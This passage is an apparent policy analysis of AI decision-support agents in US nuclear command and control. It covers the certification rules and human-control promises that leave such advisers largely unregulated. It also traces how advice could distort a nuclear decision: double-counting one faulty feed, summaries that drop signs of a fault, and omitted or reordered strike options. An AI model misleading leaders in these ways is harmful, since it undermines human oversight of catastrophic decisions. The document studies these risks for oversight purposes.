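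The exemption applies only to aircraft, mission planning and one kind of certificate. Once the targeting data are inside the aircraft, the components that pass them along need independent verification.

The rules for land-based missiles are stricter. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2026) requires nuclear certification for software that commands, controls, targets or retargets these missiles, and for associated support software. A developer could not assume that the aircraft exemption covers an AI tool that targets missiles.

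Yet some missile planning software is also uncertified. The squadron that prepares targeting materials uses an uncertified program called MERGER to build databases of launch-site details, such as latitude, longitude and local gravity. A certified program called QUICK then verifies the data. The Mission Planning Program, also uncertified, supplies data for the databases of attack options, which a certified program builds and verifies. Both uncertified programs remain under two-person control. Air Force Global Strike Command can accept these programs without certification because certified software checks their results.

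For aircraft, the manual relies on the operator's entry and doesn't mention a check. An operator entering coordinates still has a definite target to compare them with, but much of a decision-support agent's output has no such reference. No certified program can check whether an adversary's leaders are bluffing the way QUICK can check a launch site's latitude, and an officer with only a few minutes may have no source other than the agent.

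The exemption is therefore a reasonable precedent for a planning tool whose figures somebody checks against independent data, but a poor one for an agent that interprets a crisis. It is weakest when human entry has become a formality. For example, the manual doesn't specify whether an officer enters the data by pressing "confirm" on a strike option that an agent filled in. Before accepting the exemption by analogy, an assessor should watch what the officer does and find out what other information the officer has.

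The missile rules also contain the best public argument for going further. They require independent analysts to make sure that certified missile software does not contribute to an incorrect display of status information that could degrade nuclear surety. So Air Force Global Strike Command already accepts that what people see on a screen can affect surety. It applies this idea only to software that needs certification anyway, but the same reasoning could extend to screens at higher headquarters.

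### How a tool enters the certification programme

The Air Force's certification programme covers the procedures, people, equipment, software, facilities and organisations that handle, maintain or operate nuclear weapons or weapon systems, but it does not list advising on their use. The Department of the Air Force revised the programme's instruction on 17 March 2026. It described the changes as updated links and references, a new tracking tool and administrative corrections, so an adviser that was outside the programme before the revision is still outside it.

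The process starts with the programme manager, the official responsible for developing or buying the item:

1. The manager decides whether a new or modified item might need nuclear certification.
2. If so, the manager submits a Nuclear Certification Impact Statement at least 45 days before asking companies for proposals.
3. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center sends the statement to the safety, compatibility and operational specialists.
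4. The specialists either set requirements or find that none apply, in which case the manager receives a "no impact" letter.
5. Equipment and software that pass go on a master list, and units may use only certified items in nuclear operations.

The process depends on a programme manager submitting a statement, and a manager who doesn't think of a tool as nuclear has no reason to submit one. Managers are likely to overlook the nuclear connection with commercial AI software or an intelligence system such as Maven. The instruction binds the Air Force and the Space Force, but STRATCOM is a joint command, so if it bought an AI agent itself, there might be no Air Force programme manager to start the process.

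An assessor should ask for the impact statement and the "no impact" letter. The letter shows that specialists reviewed the tool and found that it had no impact. If neither document exists, probably nobody has formally assessed the tool's impact. An assessor can't tell these cases apart from the master list alone, because the tool would be missing from it in both.

### When the Air Force calls NC3 a weapon system

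The Air Force manages its nuclear communications equipment as a weapon system, the AN/USQ-225, but that system doesn't cover the whole nuclear command and control network. An adviser on the network therefore isn't necessarily treated as a weapon. According to the Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2019), the AN/USQ-225 consists of radios, terminals, and messaging and conferencing systems. It excludes other things that nuclear command and control needs, such as early-warning radars and planning systems.

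The label is still in use. Malone (2025), in *AFNWC’s NC3 Integration Directorate celebrates 10-year anniversary*, describes the office that integrates the AN/USQ-225 across the Air Force. The label helps the Air Force put one command in charge of the equipment's requirements, upkeep and changes. But it doesn't make a radio a nuclear weapon system for surety purposes, because such a system must include a nuclear weapon and a means of delivering it.

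The AN/USQ-225 has its own certificate of "mission worthiness", which officials grant after a technical assessment that the system will perform "in a known and understood manner". This test would be demanding and relevant for an AI adviser, but the instruction applies it to the communications system.

In the same instruction, the Department of the Air Force lists decision support tools as part of NC3 as a whole. It also lists decision-making as one of the five functions of nuclear command and control, including the assessment and consultation before a decision on nuclear use. A decision-support agent can therefore be part of NC3 but outside both the NC3 weapon system and the public surety rules. If a contractor says a product is "part of NC3", the assessor still has to ask which certificate it holds.

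### What is inside, outside and unclear

The table shows how the public rules apply to the kinds of tool an inventory is likely to contain. Classified directives could change any entry marked "outside" or "unclear".

| Tool | Public surety rules | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that targets or retargets land-based missiles | Inside | Air Force Global Strike Command requires nuclear certification |
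| Agent whose strike options pass into weapon software without human entry | Probably inside | It handles targeting data, and no person establishes intent in between |
| Aircraft mission planning software | Exempt from safety design certification | The operator's entry establishes intent |
| Early-warning classifier | Outside | It is part of neither a nuclear weapon system nor the AN/USQ-225; STRATCOM has separate warning rules |
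| Decision-support agent that informs staff | Outside | It acts before human intent begins |
| Intelligence or conventional planning tool, such as Maven | Outside | It acts before human intent begins, and its manager has no clear duty to submit a statement |
| Agent that receives status data from certified missile software | Unclear | The connection may need testing even if the agent does not |
| Agent that fills in an option for an officer to confirm | Unclear | The Air Force has not specified how much a person must do to "enter" data |

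The rules classify software by its connection to a weapon, so a tool labeled "outside" is not necessarily low-risk. The agent that informs STRATCOM's staff is "outside", although it may influence a president's decision more than anything in the first three rows does.

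## Checking what promises of human control require

The public surety rules leave out most AI advisers, so an assessor might look to governments' promises of human control instead. Human control means that people, not machines, decide on nuclear use. Only the promises that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022 clearly extend to the information behind a decision. The better-known statement by the United States and China covers only the decision, and Congress has mostly dealt with the decision and the launch. A 2025 UN resolution goes further, but no nuclear-weapon state voted for it.

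The words after "human control" or "a human in the loop" are the ones to check, because they specify what the human must control.

### The 2022 promises

The American promise began outside the nuclear bureaucracy. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google head Eric Schmidt, recommended limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast interview, Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, recalls suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for such decisions. He says Pentagon officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would do that. By his account, the promise got into the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy almost because officials were busy arguing about bigger issues.

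In the same interview, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the National Security Council's senior arms control official, reads the promise aloud. It commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop, in all cases, for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

"Informing" is the important word for an AI adviser, because an adviser informs the president or the people who brief the president. "Executing" covers the later steps, from sending the order to launching. The promise also applies to decisions to stop, so it would cover an agent that helps staff judge whether an enemy has ceased firing.

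The sentence doesn't define "critical" or "in the loop", and a loose reading of either term could leave an adviser outside the promise. Software that decides whether NORAD's staff see a possible launch is surely critical. A tool that summarises foreign news for a duty officer might be critical on one day in ten years. An officer who reads an agent's assessment to the president over the phone is in the loop in the ordinary sense, even if he had no way to spot a mistake in it.

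Britain and France adopted their own versions later in 2022. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes their promise of "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions". This promise covers the same actions as the American sentence, but its wording is slightly stronger because it includes control, and a person can be in a loop without controlling anything.

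It is less clear how much of the American promise still stands. Vaddi reports that a Pentagon spokesperson, answering questions about a dispute with Anthropic, confirmed that the department still requires a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use and was not considering any change. As Vaddi relays it, the statement covers deciding but not informing, the other half of the promise. The spokesperson may only have been using shorthand, but an assessor who wants to rely on "informing" should ask the department whether it still accepts the full promise. Before citing the Biden administration's October 2024 framework on AI in national security, an assessor should also confirm its exact wording on informing the president and whether the Trump administration has kept it in force.

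Not everyone involved in the promise reads it broadly. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong, expects AI throughout the network, and thinks it will greatly improve early warning. The line that matters to him is the president's first decision to use a nuclear weapon. Once nuclear weapons are flying, he says, "all bets are off", and AI might even make some later decisions about their use. That is hard to reconcile with a promise that applies "in all cases" and extends to ending a nuclear war, and it suggests that officials could agree on the wording while meaning different things by it.

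### The sentence Biden and Xi agreed on

American officials spent about two years trying to get a similar statement from China. They got one on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima. According to the White House summary of the meeting, both men said it was necessary to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The sentence doesn't mention AI, but it comes between one about the risks of AI systems and one about developing military AI prudently, so the context makes its subject clear enough. The UN General Assembly has since read it as a statement about AI.

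China's official account included the same line, according to Vaddi. He counts that as a win by the standards of arms control between the two countries, though he "wouldn't call it an agreement". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, did call it an agreement when he took reporters' questions that day, in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. A reporter pointed out that China had refused earlier that year to sign a document from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked whether Beijing's position had changed. Sullivan wouldn't speak for Beijing and said only that the two sides had not had this agreement when the leaders met at Woodside, California, a year earlier, and now they did.

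Sullivan was modest about what the sentence achieved. He saw a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything in either field, and he thought they had to start somewhere, with basic principles. He did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and he predicted no further steps. He said "No, obviously not" when asked whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would carry the agreement forward.

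The Lima sentence omits "informing" and "executing", which were both in the 2022 promises. An AI adviser that misleads a president doesn't breach it, because the president still decides. Read literally, it doesn't even rule out an automatic launch after a leader has given the order.

The two governments also did not define their terms. "Control" might mean that a leader has time and evidence to reach a judgement, or only that a leader has to say yes. "The decision" is also ambiguous. Vaddi imagines a president approving one strike option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and hit the targets. That could count as one human decision or as a long series of machine decisions. He stresses that no American nuclear delivery system has such autonomy today, and places the scenario about 30 years away.

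The leaders also did not announce a way to check whether either side keeps its word. Checking would require knowing how each country uses AI in its armed forces, which Vaddi calls a well-kept secret.

### What Trump and Xi have added

There is no sign that either government has withdrawn the sentence, but they haven't built on it much. In December 2025, neither voted for the UN resolution that took note of their statement and urged other countries to make similar ones.

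Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026. AI came up around every meeting, but the headline results concerned other matters than nuclear decisions:

| Meeting | What came out of it on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A planned protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors |
| Washington, September | A channel for handling AI incidents, and faster work on military crisis communications |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails", and an understanding that humans stay involved in military decisions |

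The May protocol comes from remarks by Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, reported in CFR's *Trump Wraps China Visit*. AsiaNews (2026) found that the summit produced no concrete announcement on AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, the White House's account of the meeting was mainly about trade, while the Chinese account put a broad strategic understanding first. A sentence that appears in both countries' accounts, as in Lima, is therefore worth more than one that appears in only one of them.

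The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House in September, while Trump resisted curbs. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes the incident channel. The channel could be useful if one side's AI system did something alarming, but it sets no requirements for the systems that advise either leader.

The Shenzhen understanding of 19 November comes closest to extending the Lima sentence. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said on television the next day that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne as *Trump,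 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI.

Bessent's version is wider than the Lima sentence because it covers military decisions in general, and so presumably nuclear ones. It is weaker because being "involved" is a lower standard than having "control", and because Bessent speaks of decisions that the AI *makes*, with people taking part. He also said the agreement was about "major" military operations, without explaining what makes an operation major. These were a treasury secretary's remarks in an interview, so it would be a mistake to read each word as if a lawyer had chosen it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. Until matching written accounts of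 it appear, an assessor should treat Bessent's version as one official's description. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The General Assembly's resolution

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution was the Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command and control.

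The resolution contains the fullest official description of what a bad adviser could do. In the preamble, the Assembly worried about "induced distortions in decision-making environments", less time to act, and AI systems that hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements that look sound. It linked these problems to accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use.

The Assembly asked for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications *systems*, including those that contain AI, whereas the other promises apply to decisions or actions. Its request would therefore cover a decision-support agent inside the network, whether or not the agent's answers were critical on a given day, but not conventional tools such as Maven.

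In the next paragraph, the Assembly narrowed its request, urging nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which AI-equipped systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell other countries how they put those policies into practice. An AI adviser doesn't initiate decisions, so a state could publish that policy without changing anything about its advisers. A request to explain how human control works in practice is more promising, because a serious answer would have to describe what people do with a machine's output.

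Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against this one. Those states include Britain and France, whose own promise already covers "informing", so the vote is poor evidence of what these governments think about human control. Mennesson and Harjani were not surprised by the vote and connect it with concerns about regulating nuclear weapons.

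The United States voted against the nuclear resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. American delegates had objected that a broader resolution on military AI risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. They may have had the same worry about the nuclear resolution. Only five countries voted against the broader resolution: the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi.

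### What Congress has written

Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 is the first American law on AI in nuclear command and control. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* explains that the section allows AI in early warning and strategic communications and keeps human judgement over decisions such as the use of nuclear weapons. Encode is an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, so it has reason to describe the law generously.

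Vaddi points to a different part, where Congress referred to "positive human actions" in executing decisions on nuclear use. He takes this to mean that the president's order is not enough. For instance, if a president delegated a decision to a commander in a regional war, that commander would also have to act. Vaddi therefore thinks section 1638 goes beyond both the 2022 promises and the Lima sentence.

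He has a good case on execution. On advice, section 1638 supports the opposite conclusion, because in Vaddi's summary Congress *promoted* AI for decision support, such as combining sensor and intelligence data. But Congress also told the department to make sure that AI adds no new risk to strategic capabilities. An assessor could use that instruction to ask for evidence about an adviser. It is probably a better basis than the more famous phrase about positive human action, which concerns a stage after the adviser has given its advice.

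Two proposals from June 2026 would turn parts of this policy into bans. The Senate Armed Services Committee put one into its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A bipartisan group had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee's ban would not cover AI advisers, because an agent that recommends a launch doesn't decide on one.

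Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a wider ban in S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). It would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to select nuclear targets, as well as to launch or detonate a weapon. Including target selection brings the ban much closer to covering the option-building tools STRATCOM wants.

How far the ban in Gillibrand's bill reaches depends on what "selection" means, which the bill doesn't define. Elsewhere, the bill distinguishes between an operator who selects a target and a weapon that finds possible targets, points them out or ranks those the operator has chosen. If the same distinction held for nuclear planning, an AI agent could propose and rank targets as long as an officer made the selection. The bill would also make it Pentagon policy that AI may support analysis and recommendations but may not replace accountable human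 judgement. A broad reading of the ban would halt much of the work on adaptive targeting, while a narrow one would require only an officer's approval.

The less noticed part of Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, could matter more to an assessor. It would create a class of "high-consequence" AI applications, and the definition mentions any use relating to nuclear command, control and communications. Before the Pentagon could use such an application, an under secretary or more senior official would have to approve it in writing, after it had been tested realistically and its known failures recorded. The people responsible for its use would need enough information to understand, as far as technically feasible, why it gave an important answer, and they would have to be able to override it in practice. Of all these commitments, only this one would require evidence about an adviser before anyone relies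 on it.

But the bill makes the designation compulsory only for a shorter list. The nuclear entry on that list covers choosing targets and carrying out a launch, so the defence secretary might have to decide whether a crisis-summary agent belongs in the class. The bill also bans both of the listed nuclear uses outright, so it is hard to see what a senior official would approve.

The committee finished its draft on 10 June, eight days after Gillibrand introduced her bill, and did not include her ban on AI targeting. On 22 October, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the think tank Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to add safeguards to the fiscal 2027 act, which suggests that the text was not yet final. An assessor reading the final act should check whether it covers target selection as well as launch, and whether it mentions advice.

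### Trying the promises on a bad briefing

The commitments differ in practice when applied to the earlier example, in which an agent counts one faulty data feed as two sensors and reports a confirmed attack. The report either goes to STRATCOM's staff, who read it and pass it on, or appears directly on the president's screen. In both versions, the president believes it and orders a strike.

| Commitment | Staff pass the answer on | The answer goes straight to the president |
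|---|---|---|
| US promise, 2022 | Probably kept, since a person was in the loop | Broken, if the answer was critical |
| British and French promise, 2022, if their leader were the one misled | Arguable: a person was involved but may not have been in control | Probably broken |
| US–China sentence, 2024 | Kept | Kept |
| Section 1638, on human action in execution | Kept | Kept |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Depends on how staff oversee the agent | Probably broken |
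| Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it | Kept | Kept |
| Senate committee's draft ban | Kept | Kept |
| S. 4656, ban on nuclear uses | Kept, unless the agent also selected targets | The same |

These readings rely on the ordinary meaning of short texts, and government lawyers might read them differently. The narrow promises exempt the agent for much the same reason the surety rules do, because they take what the person believed as given.

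The 2022 promises let an assessor check one thing, whether a critical AI output passes through a named person before reaching the president. That person should also have something to compare the output with, such as the raw sensor reports. The promises don't require this, but without it the person can only delay the output and sign off on it, not check it. A contractor who offers "a human is always in the loop" as evidence of safety has at most met the American promise, and has given no evidence that the advice is good.

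### Whether a vague promise helps

Some defenders of the Lima sentence recognize how limited it is. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) calls it helpful because it eased concern that major nuclear powers might automate launch decisions. Scharre and Depp value it as a first step, and McGuire notes that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. On this view, a sentence that both governments can repeat gives their officials a starting point for harder talks, and insisting on definitions in 2024 would probably have prevented agreement on any sentence.

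Critics can use the defenders' own evidence. If Sullivan was right that nobody was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons, the two leaders promised not to do something neither intended to do. McGuire similarly says that the United States gives up little by keeping the first decision with the president and that automating it would bring minimal benefit. Both countries, however, have strong reasons to use AI for warning and planning, which the promise allows. Vaddi, who helped secure the promise, says that you don't want "the information that gets to the president to be bad information", but the promise doesn't address that risk.

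The two sides also differ over what should come next. Chatham House proposes that either country share its analysis of particular military systems, especially those involving AI, and explain which it considers dangerous, so that the other can comment or correct mistakes. This would need no inspectors and would widen the discussion beyond launch decisions. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. For an AI adviser, one might be a rule that two sensor reports count as independent only after a person has traced them to separate sources. The General Assembly's call for states to publish how they apply human control falls between these proposals. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) says rivalry and uneven commitments limit even that step.

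The critics have the stronger case so far, though two years is a short time in arms control. The new incident channel shows that Washington and Beijing can still agree on practical arrangements for AI, which gives some support for starting small. But the wording on human control, which has been extended from nuclear weapons to military operations in general, is no more precise than before and still does not cover advice. The Chatham House proposal looks the most achievable, although it would be hardest to carry out for advisers. The other side can see a missile or a drone in tests and parades, but a government would have to reveal what software briefs its leaders before it could discuss it.

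## Tracing how advice can change a nuclear decision

Surety rules and most promises of human control take a leader's beliefs as given, so an assessor must separately work out how an adviser could change them. Indirect influence is any effect on a nuclear decision that comes from changing what people believe, which options they see or how much time they have. Avin and Amadae (2019) concede in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* that it is hard to describe a full chain of events from one compromised outlying system to an unauthorised launch. An assessor can more easily go one step at a time, asking what each person reads, what they do next and what would catch a mistake.

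Advice can reach a nuclear decision by at least five paths, and good advice can lower the risk along each of them.

| Path | What goes in | What comes out, and who sees it | Check in the way | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning assessment | Satellite and radar data | An alert with a level of confidence, for NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon | A sensor that works on a different physical principle | Sensors or screens disagree |
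| Opponent's intentions | Intercepted messages, images, speeches, news | A judgement such as "exercise" or "preparing to attack", for analysts and the president's advisers | Other analysts with separate sources | Often not until the crisis is over |
| Options | Objectives, targets, available forces | A ranked list, for planners, the STRATCOM commander and the president | Review by planners and lawyers | A missing option leaves no trace unless someone made a separate list |
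| Conventional operations | Intelligence on an opponent's forces and networks | Recommended strikes or cyberattacks, for regional commanders | A planner who knows which targets have nuclear roles | The opponent raises its nuclear alert |
| Opponent's beliefs | Speeches, purchases, leaks, accidents | An opinion about how far the other side relies on machines, held by the opponent's leaders | Public explanation and direct contact | The opponent changes its alert levels or launch plans |

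### What stopped three false warnings

The best evidence concerns warning, because false reports of an attack have reached American and Soviet officers several times.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon, its backup command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed a full-scale Soviet attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, attributes the false alarm to test data that had entered the live system. The usual account is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that officers were sceptical from the start because tension with Moscow was low, and that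 radar sites then reported no missiles.

A faulty chip caused a false alarm on 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began turning some of the zeros into 2s. SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Later the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's own screen stayed clear because its data came by another route, as defence secretary Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

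Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alerts and gave three reasons why officers disbelieved the screens: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers (*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980). They concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. GAO, however, wrote that the recent false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis.

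In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) is also uneasy about the incident. By his reconstruction, NORAD had said at least twice by 2:40 a.m. that there was no attack. Yet at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer escalated the alarm to a conference for more senior officials, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Hart and Goldwater describe the conference as a way of ending the incident, a description Podvig finds far too generous. When the fault returned on 6 June, a software patch meant to catch it failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

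In one of these alarms, a false warning nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, recounts that an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was within a minute of phoning Carter when the aide called a third time and said that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the calls to the 1979 alarm, and Kimball (2019) dates them to June 1980. If Kimball is right, officers in the command posts had probably begun to doubt the missile count before it reached Brzezinski, and staff passed the count up faster than they passed up the doubts.

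On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missile launches. Forden, Podvig and Postol think clouds high above a missile field in Montana reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensors (*False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). Stanislav Petrov, the officer whose centre validated satellite warnings, judged the alarm false because he expected the United States to open a war with a massive strike. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*.

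Petrov probably didn't prevent a war alone, since several levels of command above him would have assessed the warning too. His reasoning is still instructive because it depended on a guess about American strategy. If the United States had begun with a small strike, the same guess would have led him to dismiss a real attack.

In each case people checked a processed warning against something else, such as sensor data, another command post's screen or their own idea of how a war would start. An AI adviser would weaken this check if officers saw only its conclusion. Podvig asks readers to imagine that the 1980 screen had shown a sophisticated algorithm's assessment instead of random numbers. A call to NORAD might not have settled anything if nobody there knew how the algorithm had produced the assessment. A language model might also have removed inconsistencies from the evidence. Reports of missiles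 landing without an explosion are an obvious sign of a fault, but a summary written to be coherent could easily omit them.

### Why a second alert may add nothing

Suppose the prior odds of a real attack, meaning the odds before any alert, are 1 to 999. A warning tool detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of cases without an attack. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are not. The tool raises an alert for 99 of the attacks and 999 of the other cases, so only 99 of its 1,098 alerts, or about 9%, are real.

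An alert multiplies the odds by 99, which is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. One alert therefore raises the odds from 1:999 to 99:999, or a chance of about 9%. A second alert from an independent source multiplies them by 99 again, giving 9,801:999, or a chance of about 91%. If the second source only restates the first, the chance stays at about 9%.

| Evidence | Chance of a real attack |
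|---|---|
| One alert | 9% |
| Two alerts from independent sources | 91% |
| Two alerts, one of which restates the other | 9% |
| Two alerts from sources that share one in ten false alarms | About 50% |
| One alert, while an equally good independent sensor shows nothing | 0.1% |

The figures are invented, but they show how much the odds depend on where each report came from. Even slight sharing between sources greatly weakens their combined evidence. The last row shows the value of independence, since a second sensor that detects nothing returns the odds to their starting value. Officers relied on the same reasoning in 1980.

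AI summaries of shared data make it easy for people to count the same evidence twice, because a summary can separate a claim from its origin. The hypothetical agent that misled a president by counting one faulty feed twice could also count it three times. Suppose a warning centre writes an assessment of the feed, an intelligence office quotes the assessment in a note, and an officer asks the agent what the evidence shows. The agent finds the feed, the assessment and the note, each with its own wording and timestamp, and may report that three sources indicate a launch. Asking another AI tool for a second opinion does not help if that tool reads the same feed.

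People also make this mistake without AI. In 1979, the matching screens at four command posts looked like confirmation, but they all relied on one computer system. An officer who phones another office can ask where its information came from, but someone reading a smooth AI-written paragraph may not think to ask. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts miss. A connection between two reports provides little confirmation if both came from the same sensor.

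The same kind of software could prevent the error. If engineers make an agent list the original sensor behind every claim, it can trace shared origins through hundreds of reports faster than a duty officer could. An assessor can test whether the agent recognizes shared origins by giving it five rewordings of one report and checking how many sources it counts.

### Reading an opponent's intentions

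The prior odds come largely from intelligence about what an opponent is doing and why. If analysts raise their estimate of the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a single alert from the same warning tool means a 50% chance of attack instead of 9%. An AI tool that only summarises foreign news can therefore change how officers interpret alerts from a radar it has no connection to.

Intentions are hard to read even with perfect data. Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022) point out in *Nuclear decisionmaking, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* that a country may put its nuclear forces on alert as a deliberate threat, or because its military prefers to be ready early in a crisis. A satellite image of the alert looks the same either way. Leaders can misread intentions without AI, as in 1983, when Soviet leaders worried that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was a cover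 for an invasion.

An opponent may also feed the tool false material. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, expects adversaries to try fake audio or video of leaders, and disinformation tailored to distort warning indicators or even internal military messages. No equivalent of radar can confirm an intention, so the main check is a second group of analysts with their own sources. Durkalec and colleagues worry that agencies with different AI tools will reach contradictory conclusions and leave leaders paralysed. That would be a problem in a crisis, but the contradiction would at least show leaders that one of the conclusions is wrong.

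Better analysis could lower the risk considerably. An agent with access to decades of reports could show that an alarming troop movement happens every autumn, or that an opponent's missiles stayed in their usual places during a threatening speech. Durkalec and colleagues expect AI to help leaders judge how an opponent would react to a nuclear signal, which might persuade them not to send one.

### Generating and ordering options

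Planners usually need days, weeks or months to work out new military options. Durkalec and colleagues think AI tools could use current intelligence to suggest alternatives continuously, and could help allies agree by giving them something concrete to discuss. A president in a regional war might then be able to choose a limited or non-nuclear option that planners would otherwise not have had time to prepare, which is a strong argument for such tools.

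The danger comes from which options the agent leaves out and which it puts first. For example, reviewers may not notice that "wait for the radar" is missing from the list. If the STRATCOM commander has 30 seconds to brief the president, he will probably describe the top few options and skip the rest. Experiments can test how language models rank escalatory options and how readily people accept the ranking. In the meantime, a simple safeguard is to have planners write their own short list before they see the agent's. Any option on their list that is missing from the agent's needs an explanation.

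The nuclear strike itself is only one of the decisions that options can affect. Durkalec and colleagues identify five in an escalating regional war:

- whether to send or answer nuclear signals
- whether to use a nuclear weapon first
- how to respond to an opponent's limited use
- whether to widen the strikes
- whether to go to all-out war

An agent might recommend dispersing missiles to protect them. That advice is sensible when considered alone, but the opponent could see the movement as a threat. A test that covers only the last decision would miss this risk.

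### Conventional operations that touch nuclear forces

Advice can also affect an opponent's nuclear decisions. Suppose a planning tool recommends destroying a radar that guides an opponent's air defences and also warns of nuclear attack. A regional commander approves the strike as routine. The opponent's leaders lose part of their warning network and have to work out why it was attacked.

Avin and Amadae call systems with both nuclear and non-nuclear roles "entangled". Such systems often get less security scrutiny than nuclear ones, and an attacker may not know about their nuclear role. Durkalec and colleagues give the example of cyber operations against a nuclear command network, combined with attempts to blind satellites during a nuclear exercise. The victim could take this as preparation for a nuclear attack.

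An AI tool can be dangerous even if it only finds weapons. Shanahan argues that AI able to reliably track mobile missile launchers or submerged submarines would threaten the forces a country expects to survive a first strike. That would increase the incentive to strike first. Greater accuracy makes such a tool more dangerous, so good test results would not show that it is safe to use.

A planner who knows which targets have nuclear roles can catch a recommendation that involves one, but that knowledge may be classified above the level of the people who use the tool. If planners can give the tool a list of sensitive sites, it can flag every recommendation that involves one, even across thousands of targets. It could also look for targets that serve the same military purpose without affecting the opponent's warning network. The tool could still miss sites that aren't on the list, and planners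 might first learn of the mistake from the opponent's reaction.

### What an opponent believes about the other side's AI

The 1979 false alarm also worried the Soviet leadership. Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about the warning, according to the National Security Archive. The United States replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable, a response that one senior State Department adviser considered gratuitously insulting. After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked whether American alert measures could set off Soviet ones in a chain reaction. A defence official would not rule this out, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

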